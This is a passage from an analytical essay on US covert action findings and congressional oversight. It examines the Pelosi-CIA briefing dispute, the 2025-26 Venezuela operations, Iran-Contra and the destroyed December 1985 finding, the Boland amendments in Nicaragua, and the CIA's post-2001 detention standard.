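The second dispute was about interrogation. In September 2002, CIA officers briefed Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, and Porter Goss, its Republican chairman, on the agency's methods for questioning terrorism suspects. By 2009 those methods were public and Pelosi was Speaker. That May the CIA sent Congress a table of its past briefings. According to the table, the September 2002 briefing covered techniques that officers had already used on a prisoner.

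Pelosi disagreed. She said the briefers had told her that the agency was not using waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, and she accused the CIA of misleading Congress. Goss remembered being told what the CIA was doing. Leon Panetta, the agency's new director, defended his officers. But he had warned when he sent the table that it drew on old memoranda and notes of what people recalled, and that Congress would have to judge its accuracy.

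The table listed four briefings in 2002 for Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate committee. Graham recorded his daily activities in small notebooks, and when he checked them he found that three of the four briefings had not taken place on the dates given. The CIA conceded the point. But he could not have written classified details in the notebooks, so he could not use them to show what the briefers had said.

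Pelosi had no comparable record of her own briefing. emptywheel also points out that the Bush administration made no record of some interrogation briefings. When only the briefers write an account, they can describe a vague warning as full disclosure, perhaps sincerely. A member of Congress who writes the only account may be tempted to understate what was disclosed, and Rockefeller seems to have written his letter partly to protect himself. The obvious remedy is a short written record that both sides agree on the same day, with one copy in a CIA safe and another in the committee's.

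In 2010, Congress chose something weaker, a log of recipients and dates that the president, the party under scrutiny, keeps. The rule covers findings and notices of changes to them, but not Gang of Four briefings on other activities. It also does not require anyone to record what the briefers said or how the leaders responded, so the same arguments could easily happen again.

### Is eight too few?

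Bayh's argument from 1980 is still the best one for a small audience. A president who fears leaks may tell nobody if he would otherwise have to tell two whole committees, so it is better to let him tell only eight members. Hoekstra defended the practice on similar grounds after the surveillance program became public, and added that leaders with concerns could take them straight to the president. The Senate committee hoped in 1980 that consultation would let leaders "share the President's burden on difficult decisions", which presumably requires a president to speak candidly about his doubts. He is more likely to do that with eight people than with several dozen.

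Democrats have made the argument about leaks too. In July 2018, Nancy Pelosi and other Democratic leaders objected when Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, let every member of both committees see highly sensitive documents that he had promised to confine to a select group. They warned that he could put sources and methods at risk, according to her office. The documents did not concern a covert action, but nine years after her fight with the CIA, Pelosi evidently still saw value in limiting who could read sensitive material.

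Harman and Rockefeller argued the opposite from experience, saying that leaders who can't get advice can't judge what they hear. The political scientist Loch Johnson, quoted by Just Security, found a more basic problem with the committees as a whole, which is that "cheerleaders" for the intelligence agencies have outnumbered the members who press for accountability. Overseers who spend their time with secretive agencies, cut off from colleagues and voters, may come to see things as the agencies do. They also have little to gain from resisting, because intelligence has no natural public constituency.

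The leaders' silence is a bigger problem for anyone who later wants to check the reasons for a decision. Bush, Cheney and Hayden all cited the leaders' knowledge or support to defend the surveillance program. Rockefeller complained in 2005 that nobody had given the leaders a chance to approve or disapprove, but Cheney said in 2009 that he had asked them directly. Without agreed minutes, officials may later treat a leader's silence in a closed briefing as consent.

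The fear of leaks is a much stronger reason to limit the number of readers than to stop eight people who already know the secret from keeping notes in a government safe.

### Venezuela and the disputes of 2025 and 2026

On October 15, 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a newspaper report that he had signed a finding, and he confirmed that he had authorized CIA operations in Venezuela. Presidents almost never confirm such operations in a named country. "I authorized for two reasons, really," he said, according to Michigan Public's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela* (2025). The reasons he gave were that Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and that drugs were coming from there.

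Trump would not say whether the CIA could act against Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. He had denied that his goal was regime change, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, favored overthrowing Maduro, according to a person cited in the Daily Herald's *Trump says he has authorized covert CIA action in Venezuela*. Just Security found drug trafficking a weak rationale, because little of the cocaine and almost none of the fentanyl that enters the United States passes through Venezuela. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, said that Americans deserved to know whether this was a regime-change operation.

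Trump's answer gave the public a dated statement of his reasons, which is rare. Anyone who had read the finding could compare the two, but if the finding gave a different objective, secrecy rules would have kept those readers from telling Shaheen or anyone else without clearance.

In January 2026, US forces captured Maduro in a raid on Caracas. He had been under a US indictment for drug trafficking since 2020, so the raid fits the drug rationale as well as it fits a plan to remove him. Rubio said afterwards that the administration had not told Congress in advance because the timing depended on conditions on the ground, and Trump said that Congress leaks. These are the usual arguments about speed and secrecy. However, the rules on findings did not apply because the raid was an openly acknowledged military operation.

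The rules on covert action findings also did not govern the American strikes on alleged drug boats, which began in September 2025. Special operations units under the Defense Department carried out the strikes, and officials told the Daily Herald that the CIA had no direct role. The defense committees oversee sensitive military activities, and the Pentagon does not typically notify Congress before those that support a larger operation. No rule required Trump to give the Gang of Eight a written statement of the strikes' purpose.

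Intelligence agencies that help the military must still keep the intelligence committees informed of their own significant activities. In October 2025, after ten strikes and at least 43 deaths, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, accused the administration of breaking that duty (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency*, 2025). In their letter, Himes and Warner (2025) asked for a written answer on whether intelligence lawyers had independently analyzed the legality of the strikes. Both men belonged to the Gang of Eight. Because the strikes were public, they could publish their objection at once, whereas Rockefeller had to keep his in a sealed envelope for more than two years.

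Nobody outside government can tell how often presidents restrict notice of covert actions. *Trump's Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding* (Turse, 2026) counted more than 20 military interventions and conflicts under Trump, and warned that the true number could be much higher, partly because the covert action statute lets the CIA fight in secret. Some members of the Gang of Eight will soon swap roles. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), which calls on Congress to demand answers about the intelligence agencies, notes that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. From January 2027 they will chair both intelligence committees and will be able to bring an investigation to a vote, which Rockefeller could not do in 2006.

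## Iran-Contra: three findings, one of them destroyed

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held by pro-Iranian extremists in Lebanon. President Reagan signed three findings for the sales in about six weeks, and the reasons in the first differ from those in the last. After the sales became public, his national security adviser tore up the first finding on the day he learned that investigators wanted to see the files.

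Three inquiries then compared what officials remembered with what they had written at the time. A review board under former senator John Tower reported in February 1987, committees of both houses of Congress reported that November, and an independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, brought prosecutions into the 1990s. Because of their work, Iran-Contra is probably the best-documented test of whether a finding holds officials to their original reasons.

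Officials also had a strong motive to change those reasons. The United States was urging other countries not to arm Iran, which was at war with Iraq, and Reagan had promised never to bargain with terrorists. Anyone defending the sales in public therefore needed a purpose other than ransom.

### Missiles before any finding

The first sales went through Israel. According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988), Israel sent 96 American-made anti-tank missiles to Iran on August 20, 1985, and 408 more on September 14. The captors released one hostage, the Reverend Benjamin Weir, the same day.

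No written finding covered these shipments, despite Reagan's directive of that January. Charles Cooper of the Justice Department later argued that they had not needed one because the CIA had taken no part. *President Reagan*, a chapter of Independent Counsel Walsh's final report, points out that Reagan's orders also required a written determination before any other agency carried out a covert action.

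Without a written finding, investigators could not establish whether Reagan had approved the first shipment in advance. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, testified that Reagan had. Reagan's diary for August 23 mentions a secret telephone call from McFarlane about the hostages and "a few decisions" that were easy to make. The independent counsel thought the entry suggested approval of the Israeli shipment, but Israel had sent the first missiles three days earlier, so the entry fits the September delivery better.

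In November, Israel planned to send 80 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles by way of Portugal. McFarlane told Reagan about the coming shipment while they were in Geneva for a summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He also telephoned George Shultz, the secretary of state, who saw the plan as "a straight-out arms-for-hostages deal" and objected. When Portugal refused to let the cargo through, Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, asked the CIA for help. An airline that the agency secretly owned carried 18 of the missiles to Tehran. As a cover story, officials called the cargo oil-drilling equipment.

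The Iranians rejected the HAWKs because they had expected a missile that could hit high-flying aircraft, and no hostage came home. But the flight brought the CIA under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required a presidential finding. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, heard about the flight on November 25 and angrily told a subordinate that "we can't do that without a Finding". He ordered the staff to do nothing more until they had one, and testified that he had wanted it to cover the flight retroactively.

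### December 5: a trade for hostages

Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, dictated a draft finding after two officers briefed him. He headed it with the number of the Hughes-Ryan section and gave its scope as "Hostage Rescue—Middle East". It authorized the CIA to help private parties obtain the release of the American hostages, and allowed munitions to go to the government of Iran, which was "taking steps to facilitate the release". It instructed the director of the CIA not to brief Congress until the president directed otherwise. The last sentence ratified everything US officials had already done, a retroactive approval that current law forbids.

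The text contains no other objective. Someone who read only this page would conclude that the United States was giving Iran weapons to get American citizens back.

William Casey, the CIA's director, sent the finding to the White House on November 26 and recommended that Reagan sign it. Vice Admiral John Poindexter, who was about to succeed McFarlane, held on to it for more than a week while McMahon pestered him. Reagan signed it at his morning briefing on December 5. Poindexter's notes of the briefing mention the finding. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, was also there, but testified that he had racked his brains and could remember nothing of it. Poindexter could not recall what he had advised the president to do.

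The signed original went into a safe at the National Security Council. Poindexter allowed no copies, even for the CIA, whose officers had asked for the document to protect themselves. He did not mention the finding when he briefed Shultz by telephone that day. Reagan was just as careful. In his diary for December 5, he refers to "our undercover effort to free our 5 hostages" and adds that he "won't even write in this diary what we're up to".

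### January: a wider purpose

Two days later Reagan met his senior advisers. Shultz argued that the plan amounted to making deals with terrorists. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, said it would break the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts what other countries may do with American weapons. According to Shultz, Reagan answered that the American people would never forgive him if he let a legal question stop him from getting the hostages out.

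The plan was losing momentum when Amiram Nir, an adviser to Israel's prime minister, brought a new version to Washington on January 2, 1986. Israel would send Iran 4,000 anti-tank missiles, and Iran would arrange the release of all five Americans after the first 500. Poindexter saw that this needed a finding. He also noted that they were "already pregnant for 500", referring to the missiles sent in 1985 without a finding.

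A CIA lawyer who knew nothing of the December finding wrote a first draft that authorized arms for Iran but did not mention hostages. The version that Sporkin edited on January 3 did not mention them either. Sporkin set out two alternatives for the president, ordering the CIA's director to report to Congress or ordering him not to. North then drafted a covering memorandum that described Nir's plan as a way to bring about "a more moderate government in Iran".

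On January 6 Poindexter showed Reagan a draft of the finding as a proposal to discuss at a full meeting the next day. Reagan did not realize it was only a proposal, so he read it and signed it. At the meeting, Shultz and Weinberger argued against a plan that the president had already approved in writing.

Reagan signed the final version on January 17. It differed from the draft only in adding "third parties" to the list of those the CIA could assist. Reagan did not read the covering memorandum. Poindexter briefed him from it and wrote "RR per JMP" on its approval line. The weapons would now come from American stocks, and the CIA would sell them to Iran through a middleman.

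The finding listed three purposes: a more moderate government in Iran, intelligence about Iran's intentions, and the release of the hostages and an end to further terrorism by their captors. The January 6 text was almost identical, so somebody had evidently restored the hostages' release after January 3. Reagan also directed that Congress not be told. Its members learned of the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them.

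### Fuller thinking or a better-looking reason?

Poindexter told Congress in July 1987 that the December text was very narrow and had never represented the total thinking on the subject. He said the CIA had written it before anyone had discussed the issue thoroughly, and that the January version laid out the objectives properly.

This argument has some merit. Sporkin was rushing to solve a legal problem for his own agency, working from what two officers had told him. The National Security Council staff had circulated a draft directive on a new policy toward Iran in June 1985, five months before the HAWK flight, though Weinberger called it "almost too absurd to comment on". On December 7, before anyone drafted the January finding, Reagan wrote in his diary that the plan could free the hostages and also "help some officials in Iran who want better relationship with us". The January text mentioned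 the hostages again, which also counts a little in Poindexter's favor, because someone who only wanted to disguise a ransom would have left them out.

The deal changed much less than the reasons did. On December 4 North had sent Poindexter an hour-by-hour timetable that began with 300 missiles for one American. Nir's plan also exchanged a set number of missiles for a set number of people. A CIA officer recalled that North then asked for the oldest missiles in the Army's warehouses and did not care whether they worked well. The congressional committees noted that this was hard to reconcile with a plan to win friends in Tehran. The covering memorandum of January 17 justified the sales partly by Israeli fears that Iran's position in the war was deteriorating. Weinberger, Shultz and McMahon all testified that US intelligence indicated the opposite.

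Reagan's diary for January 17 may be the most telling evidence. On the day he signed a finding with three purposes, he wrote that he had given the go-ahead for "our effort to get our 5 hostages out of Lebanon", which involved selling missiles to Iran. Raul (1987), in *Declassification of Report*, summarized a draft of the congressional report for the White House counsel. He included North's statement to investigators in November 1986 that, with the president, "it always came back to the hostages".

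In December 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Shielded Iran Deal Details, Sources Say* cited anonymous officials who called the dialogue with Iranian moderates only an excuse. They also said, wrongly, that the January finding did not mention the hostages. So few people had seen the document that even insiders could misdescribe it.

Reagan, at least, was probably sincere about the wider aim, but it does not seem to be why he sold the missiles. The January finding lists the three purposes without ranking them, so a defender could later stress whichever sounded best. The December text was cruder and probably closer to the deciding reason. By January, Shultz had also explained to the president and Poindexter why a plain swap would look bad.

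The January finding is a contemporaneous record for the 1986 sales, but the 1985 sales had ended before anyone drafted it. In November 1986, the administration used the January reasons to explain the whole affair, which gave the 1985 shipments a purpose that appears in no finding from the time.

### "They'll have a field day with this"

In November 1986 Poindexter briefed the president's other advisers and then the leaders of Congress. Each time he began with the January finding and left out the HAWK flight and the finding of December 5. Reagan and several others who knew better were present, but none of them corrected him. McFarlane and North rewrote an internal chronology to claim that US officials had believed the HAWK flight carried oil-drilling parts. According to the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, North later testified that McFarlane had told him they were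 doing this because the December finding described a swap of arms for hostages too directly and would embarrass the president.

On the morning of November 21, Reagan authorized Attorney General Edwin Meese to sort out the conflicting accounts. Meese telephoned Poindexter that afternoon and asked for the relevant documents. Poindexter passed the request to Paul Thompson, a Navy commander who was both his military assistant and the council's lawyer. Thompson kept all three findings in one envelope in his safe.

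By Poindexter's account, Thompson brought in the envelope, pulled out the December finding and said something like "They'll have a field day with this." Poindexter read it, tore it up and dropped it into the burn basket behind his desk. He testified that he had forgotten the document existed. Critics were already accusing Reagan of trading arms for hostages, and the finding gave the same impression. Poindexter wanted to spare the president "a significant political embarrassment". He also testified that Reagan had not authorized him to destroy it.

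Arthur Liman, the Senate committee's chief counsel, put it to Poindexter that a finding represents a decision of the president. Poindexter conferred with his lawyer and replied that he did not believe a finding was "discussed in any statute". He said it appeared in presidential directives and was an artifact of what the statute called a determination. This was a quibble. Hughes-Ryan used the verb "finds" rather than the noun, but the paper Poindexter tore up cited Hughes-Ryan in its heading. That paper was also the only signed evidence of the president's decision, even if it was only an artifact of it.

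A larger problem with his explanation is that if the December text misdescribed the policy, he could have handed investigators all three findings and explained how the thinking had developed. He seems to have expected that they would believe the earliest one if they saw it.

The other two people in the room changed their accounts. According to the independent counsel's chapter *Paul B. Thompson*, Thompson first told congressional investigators under oath that he had never seen the December finding. After Poindexter testified, Thompson remembered fetching the file and watching him rip up a page with some remark such as "This has no future." North described the destruction at his own trial in 1989. Before Poindexter's trial, he claimed he had not known what the paper was when Poindexter destroyed it, but the judge did not believe him.

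On the same day, after an interview with Meese, McFarlane reported to Poindexter that the failure to tell Congress about the Israeli transfers might be covered if Reagan had made a "mental finding" beforehand. Such a finding would have had no date or text, so Reagan could later have given any reasons for it.

### How investigators recovered the contents

Poindexter destroyed the signed finding, but its wording survived in Sporkin's draft, which the CIA kept and gave to the congressional investigators. Casey's memorandum sending the draft to the White House also survived, as did Poindexter's notes of the December 5 briefing.

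None of this proved that Reagan had signed the finding. A week or so before Poindexter testified, the White House was still saying that it "never went to the President, period", a statement Raul found in the committees' draft. Tearing up the finding had protected this denial for nearly eight months when Poindexter contradicted it under a grant of immunity. A spokesman then said that Reagan did not remember the document but might have approved it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings*.

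Computer messages filled in much of the rest. Poindexter and North wrote to each other through a private channel that Poindexter, a computer expert, had set up. In the last week of November 1986, he deleted 5,012 messages and North deleted 736. But White House technicians kept the routine back-up tapes dating from November 15, so investigators could read nearly everything. In one message, from November 20, 1985, North told Poindexter in advance that 80 HAWKs were going to Iran and that five Americans would come out.

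Officials' private notes were just as damaging to the cover story. Charles Hill, an aide to Shultz, wrote the word "HAWKS" in his note of McFarlane's call from Geneva on November 18, 1985. A year later, when Casey was preparing to tell Congress about oil-drilling equipment, the State Department's legal adviser cited Hill's note and said he would leave the government if Casey gave that testimony. Cooper decided that Casey could not testify as planned, but the independent counsel still judged Casey's actual testimony incomplete and inaccurate.

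Weinberger also took notes, and on November 24, 1986, he recorded Poindexter telling the senior advisers that McFarlane had handled the 1985 sales alone, with no documentation. According to Regan's notes of the same meeting, Meese said the president had not known about the HAWKs, although Shultz had told Meese two days earlier that he had. By the time Walsh's office obtained the withheld notes of this meeting and an earlier one, memories had faded and time limits on prosecution had run out, so it could not investigate effectively or prosecute the false statements.

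Two CIA cables about the HAWK flight are missing from an otherwise complete set of 78. Investigators had to rely on people who remembered one of them, including the communicator who had sent it and been shocked by its contents.

The record survived mostly because people with no part in the cover-up had written things down for their own purposes, in places that Poindexter did not control or did not think of.

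### What Reagan remembered deciding

On November 6, 1986, Reagan told reporters that the story from the Middle East had "no foundation". In a televised speech a week later, he acknowledged selling arms, denied that they were ransom, and gave four goals: a new relationship with Iran, an honorable end to its war with Iraq, an end to state-sponsored terrorism, and the safe return of the hostages. The January finding supports part of this list, but its three purposes do not include ending the war. The only goal in the December finding is the hostages' release.

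At a press conference on November 19, a reporter asked Reagan whether the United States had condoned any shipments before the January finding. He said it had not. His aides issued a correction that night, admitting that a third country had been involved. According to Shultz, Reagan told him privately that same week that he had known about the HAWKs, "but that wasn't arms for hostages!"

In March 1987 Reagan told the country that what began as "a strategic opening to Iran" had "deteriorated, in its implementation, into trading arms for hostages". The findings run in the opposite order, with the trade in December 1985 and the opening in January 1986. His diary for July 1985 does mention Iranian officials who wanted talks, so he did not invent the opening afterward. But the day before that entry, he had already written that the contact "could be a breakthrough on 7 kidnap victims". By October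 1987 he was flatly denying that there had been a trade.

Reagan gave three different accounts within a month to the Tower board, whose members were Tower, former senator Edmund Muskie and Brent Scowcroft. On January 26, 1987, he said that he had approved the Israeli shipment in August 1985, and he endorsed McFarlane's testimony that he had. On February 11 he said that he had gone over the matter with Regan and had not approved the shipment in advance. He then wrote to the board that he had let himself "be influenced by others' recollections, not my own" and that the simple truth was "I don't remember -- period."

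He also told the board at first that the HAWK shipment had gone back to Israel because he objected to it. At the second interview he could remember nothing about it. Without a dated finding to settle whether he had approved the August sale beforehand, the board concluded that he most likely had.

Even when a text survived, reading it did not necessarily correct Reagan's account of his reasons. In late 1987, answering written questions from the grand jury, he said he did not recall signing the unsigned December finding. After reading it, he believed he would have understood it to cover both the hostages and a dialogue with moderate Iranian leaders, which the text does not mention. When Walsh's lawyers showed him his old diary entries in 1992, he had forgotten most of the events but stood by the views he had recorded. The independent counsel concluded that Reagan had convinced himself he was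 not trading arms for hostages. If so, he could have read the whole record without feeling that it contradicted him.

### The money that no finding covered

Some of the profits from the sales went to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, whose funding Congress had cut off. No finding covered this diversion, which became the most controversial part of the scandal. Reagan had signed earlier findings on Nicaragua, but the January finding on Iran does not mention the Contras or any profit.

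Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general who also ran North's secret supply line to the Contras, was the middleman for the sales. During 1986 his organization collected about $16 million more from Iran than it passed on for the weapons and their delivery. The Army accidentally increased this surplus by looking up the wrong stock number and charging the CIA $3,469 per missile instead of $8,435. About $4 million from the sales reached the Contras.

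North told Israeli officials on December 6, 1985, the day after Reagan signed the first finding, that he wanted to use future profits in Nicaragua. Poindexter testified that he approved the scheme in February 1986 and deliberately did not ask Reagan, so that the president would have "some future deniability". Congress had tried to end this kind of plausible denial eleven years earlier. Investigators learned of the scheme from a single memorandum that North had not shredded, and they never proved that Reagan knew.

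A finding can only record the reasons of the president who signs it. By January 1986 the man organizing the arms sales had his own purpose for them, and the procedure didn't require him to write it down.

### Few penalties, and the case for the defense

The laws on findings carried no criminal penalties, so prosecutors charged people mainly with what they had done to hide the facts. A jury convicted Poindexter in April 1990 of conspiracy, obstructing Congress and making false statements. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 1991 because of testimony he had given under immunity. Prosecutors never charged the destruction of the finding as a separate crime. They had avoided his immunized testimony so thoroughly that they first learned of the destruction at North's trial in April 1989.

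McFarlane pleaded guilty to four misdemeanors for withholding information from Congress. A grand jury indicted Weinberger in June 1992 for obstruction, perjury and false statements. President George H. W. Bush, who as vice president had attended the briefing of January 17, 1986, pardoned him twelve days before his trial was due to begin. Walsh brought no charges against Reagan, because he could not prove that the president had known of the crimes or had deliberately lied about them.

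Eight Republicans on the congressional committees, including then-Congressman Dick Cheney, dissented from the majority's report. They saw mistakes of judgment rather than a breakdown of the rule of law. They relied heavily on the president's constitutional powers in foreign affairs and wanted Congress to stop its own leaks before complaining about secrecy.

The legal defense of the sales was respectable. No statute yet required findings to be in writing, and Cooper argued that if Reagan had told McFarlane to go ahead with the HAWK shipment, he had in effect made the finding that Hughes-Ryan required. Even the independent counsel accepted that Reagan's fear for the hostages' lives was not a frivolous reason for secrecy, and that Meese's view of the notice rules was not legally insupportable. But Reagan's own directive required written findings, and the defense depends on a conversation he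 could not remember.

### How well the findings worked

The need for a finding made the CIA more careful. McMahon stopped further flights until he had one, and Sporkin later argued with his staff over whether the agency could lend its name to a sale it did not control. The requirement had little effect on the president, who signed one finding that nobody had properly reviewed and another by accident. Under the administration's usual procedure, committees of senior officials reviewed a proposal and approved it in writing before any finding reached him, according to the Los Angeles Times. Poindexter bypassed them. Officials have to think a proposal through before the president signs the finding, and his signature does not prove that they did.

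The findings did not stop officials from substituting a better reason in November 1986, but they made it harder. Poindexter tore up the December finding because it was specific and Reagan had signed it. He would not have needed to if it had been as vague as Carter's on Afghanistan. The attempt to replace the original reason failed only because other people had copies, notes and back-up tapes, which is a good argument for the current rule that the intelligence committees must receive signed copies.

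Responsibility was clearest where a signed finding survived. Nobody could seriously deny that Reagan had authorized the 1986 arms sales. Investigators had to piece together his approval of the August and November 1985 shipments from diaries and contradictory testimony. They had only Poindexter's word that he alone had decided to divert money to the Contras.

Because the January finding listed the policy's goals, outsiders could judge the policy by its results. The congressional committees compared the arms sales with those goals and called them a failure, but they could do this only after the scandal broke. When the United States delivered 1,000 missiles to Iran in February 1986 and no hostage came home, the intelligence committees did not know the finding existed, so nobody in Congress could ask why the sales continued.

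## Written reasons compared with conduct in three other operations

Poindexter could tear up the December finding because he had allowed no copies. The documents behind three other operations survived: the CIA's support for the Contras from 1981, its detention of terrorism suspects after 2001, and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Enough about them is now public to compare what officials wrote beforehand with what they did.

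### Nicaragua and the arms for El Salvador

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in July 1979 after a civil war that drove out the dictator Anastasio Somoza. US intelligence found that they were helping Marxist rebels in neighboring El Salvador, and Reagan came into office looking for ways to support the Sandinistas' opponents. Some of the Contras had served in Somoza's National Guard, while others had fought against him and felt that the Sandinistas had betrayed the revolution. Both groups wanted to remove the new government.

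Reagan signed his *Finding Pursuant to Section 662* (1981) on December 1 of that year, and censors blacked out parts of it before its release. The legible words under the heading "Purpose" are an instruction to support and conduct paramilitary operations against Nicaragua. They describe an activity, which was all Hughes-Ryan required, though the redacted text may also state an objective. The administration told Congress that its objective was to stop the Sandinistas from spreading revolution and sending arms to El Salvador.

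This soon became hard to believe. In April 1982 Eden Pastora, a hero of the revolution who had broken with the Sandinistas, declared war on them and insisted on fighting in southern Nicaragua. El Salvador lies to the north, so his men were badly placed to intercept anything on its way there. Casey wanted to back him anyway. Casey's deputy, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected that the finding did not authorize it, and retired at the end of June. Donald Gregg, who handled covert action on the National Security Council staff, agreed with Inman and drafted a new finding in July. Poindexter, then a military adviser at the White House, replied that "the earlier Finding covers it", although a confirmation might be good now that they had "a better idea as to where we are going".

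The CIA supported Pastora without any change to the finding, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair. Two officials who knew the program well thought it had gone beyond its authorization, and a third could answer, perhaps correctly, that the finding's wording did not rule it out.

### A ban on a purpose

By the fall of 1982 newspapers were describing a growing American war in Nicaragua. Administration spokesmen said that the United States was protecting El Salvador and did not want to overthrow anyone. Boland's amendment to a defense spending bill made that denial a legal condition by barring the CIA from spending money "for the purpose of" overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The House passed the amendment by 411 votes to 0, and it became law in December. The administration disliked it but could hardly oppose it after denying that it sought to overthrow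 the government.

The wording did not specify whose purpose counted. If the United States paid the Contras in order to stop arms shipments, its purpose was lawful, whatever the Contras wanted. A supporter could argue this sincerely, because governments often back allies who want more than they do. But under this reading, evidence of how the Contras used the money could not by itself prove a violation. The congressional committees later described the compromise as based "more on semantics than substance".

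Senator Patrick Leahy visited Central America in January 1983 with Senate Intelligence Committee staff. He found that the program was growing beyond the limits the committee thought it had, and that executive officials were unsure of American objectives. In March, 37 House members warned Reagan that the CIA might be breaking the law. When asked in April whether his administration was trying to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, Reagan said, "No, because that would be violating the law." This was an odd answer to a question about purpose, because Reagan inferred what the government was doing from what the law allowed.

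In July the House voted to end aid to the Contras. Hoping to prevent a cutoff, the administration accepted the Senate Intelligence Committee's proposal to write a new finding that defined the program's purposes. Casey showed the senators a draft by August, and lawyers from several departments worked on the text. Of the events in these three operations, this came closest to how findings ought to work, because the overseers noticed that the aim had drifted and got the president to restate it before the next phase began.

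The new aim in September 1983 was to press the Sandinistas into signing a treaty that included free elections. The administration also promised to limit paramilitary aid to citizens of third countries. The investigating committees later pointed out a contradiction. The administration had renounced a military victory to get Congress's agreement, but Reagan believed that the Sandinistas could not win a free election, so presumably they would agree to one only if they faced military defeat. An official who took the stated aim seriously therefore had a reason to seek a military victory.

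Congress soon turned to limits that did not depend on motives. In December 1983 it capped CIA spending on the Contras at $24 million for fiscal 1984 and barred the agency from covering any shortfall from its contingency reserve, according to the provision held by the Reagan Library. The CIA had been preparing for such a limit since July, when it asked the Defense Department for $28 million worth of free equipment that would not count as its own spending. The Pentagon's general counsel concluded that most of this would be illegal, and the agency received three surplus Cessna aircraft at no charge.

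Under the cap, the money ran out by May 1984 and the CIA had to step back. That October a second Boland Amendment barred intelligence agencies from spending that had either the purpose or "the effect of supporting" the Contras' military operations, so nobody would have to prove intent any more. Poindexter and North decided that the ban did not apply to the National Security Council staff, who took over the work with money from Saudi Arabia and later from the Iran arms sales.

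### The mines

Before the money ran out, an interagency group reviewed the program and recommended using the time left "to bring the Nicaragua situation to a head in 1984". What the CIA did next fits that internal objective much better than it fits the finding. The operation put three magnetic mines in Sandino harbor on January 7, 1984, and more at Corinto on February 29. By the end of March there were plans to support an attack by Pastora on the port of San Juan del Norte in the hope of installing a provisional government, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to overthrow the existing one.

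North, the National Security Council's link to the CIA, prepared memoranda for the president on even minor operations. One, in November 1983, proposed giving the Contras 3,000 more weapons, and Reagan approved it. Congress received far less detail. In early April 1984, the American public learned of the US role in the mining. Nicaragua filed a case against the United States on April 9 (International Court of Justice, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, 1984), and on April 26 Casey apologized for telling Congress too little.

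The law already required the CIA to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". But the administration had briefed them on the September finding, and closing a country's ports does put pressure on its government, so officials could tell themselves that the mines were a detail of an operation Congress knew about. The law now addresses that gap by requiring them to report a "significant undertaking" under an existing finding.

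Reagan had asked for another $21 million for the Contras. After the mining, the Speaker of the House declared the request dead, and Congress provided no more money that year. Congress did not have to establish what the mines had been for in order to refuse.

### A standard for detention

On September 17, 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush signed a memorandum of notification that let the CIA capture and detain people in secret. Before then, the agency had only limited authority to hold named individuals until prosecutors charged them. The memorandum covered anyone who posed "a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or American interests, or who was planning terrorist activities. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation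 Program* (2014), the CIA had wide discretion over whom to hold, on what evidence and for how long.

Radsan, who joined the CIA's legal staff in 2002, has asked how far a president may delegate choices like these, and whether a president could name fifty members of al-Qaeda and leave the agency to pursue "similarly situated persons." A description is harder to check than a list of names because whom it covers depends on the people who apply it, and CIA officials soon loosened the one in this case.

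George Tenet, the agency's director, at first required written requests and approvals for every capture and detention. In December 2001 the head of operations dropped that rule and gave officers in one area blanket approval to decide who met the standard. By March 2002 headquarters was telling officers that they could hold someone unimportant who might have information about someone important, which goes beyond Bush's wording. A year later the agency's counterterrorism lawyers corrected this in a cable telling officers that they could not detain a person "merely upon a suspicion that he or she has valuable information".

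Senate staff later reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and identified at least 119 detainees. At least 26 of them, or 22 percent, did not meet the standard. This count is cautious because the staff included only people the CIA itself had judged to fall outside the memorandum, and left out those about whom its officers disagreed. One was an intellectually disabled man whom the CIA held to pressure a relative, using recordings of his crying. Two had been CIA sources. Another went through ice-water baths and 66 hours of standing without sleep before officers concluded that he was probably not the man they were looking for.

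The CIA did not know how many people it had held, but it told Congress and the public that there had been fewer than 100. In January 2009, a CIA officer briefed Michael Hayden, then the director, on additional detainees. The officer recorded Hayden's instruction in an e-mail sent to nobody else: "pick whatever date i needed to make that happen but the number is 98". The agency later said that Hayden had not thought the difference particularly significant.

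In its reply to the study, the CIA (2013) conceded that it had detained some people under a "flawed interpretation" of its authority, but argued that others held under the wrong standard would have met the right one. The senators reported that the agency said it had wrongfully detained "far fewer" than 26 people but gave no figure, although PBS's *Senate, CIA agree interrogation program mismanaged* quotes it as acknowledging "at least six". Timing may explain some of the mismatch. The agency was answering a draft, according to the CIA's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014), and the senators later revised it.

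The counts of six and 26 differ widely, but both sides were measuring against the same sentence. They had no such sentence for judging whether harsh interrogation worked, because nobody had defined success in advance. The senators examined 20 cases in which the CIA credited interrogation with stopping a plot or catching a terrorist, and found all 20 claims wrong in fundamental respects. CIA reviewers found 11 of the 20 consistently accurate and the other nine flawed to varying degrees, but concluded that every one supported the agency's overall claim. The two sides agreed that the CIA had never properly studied the effectiveness of interrogation.

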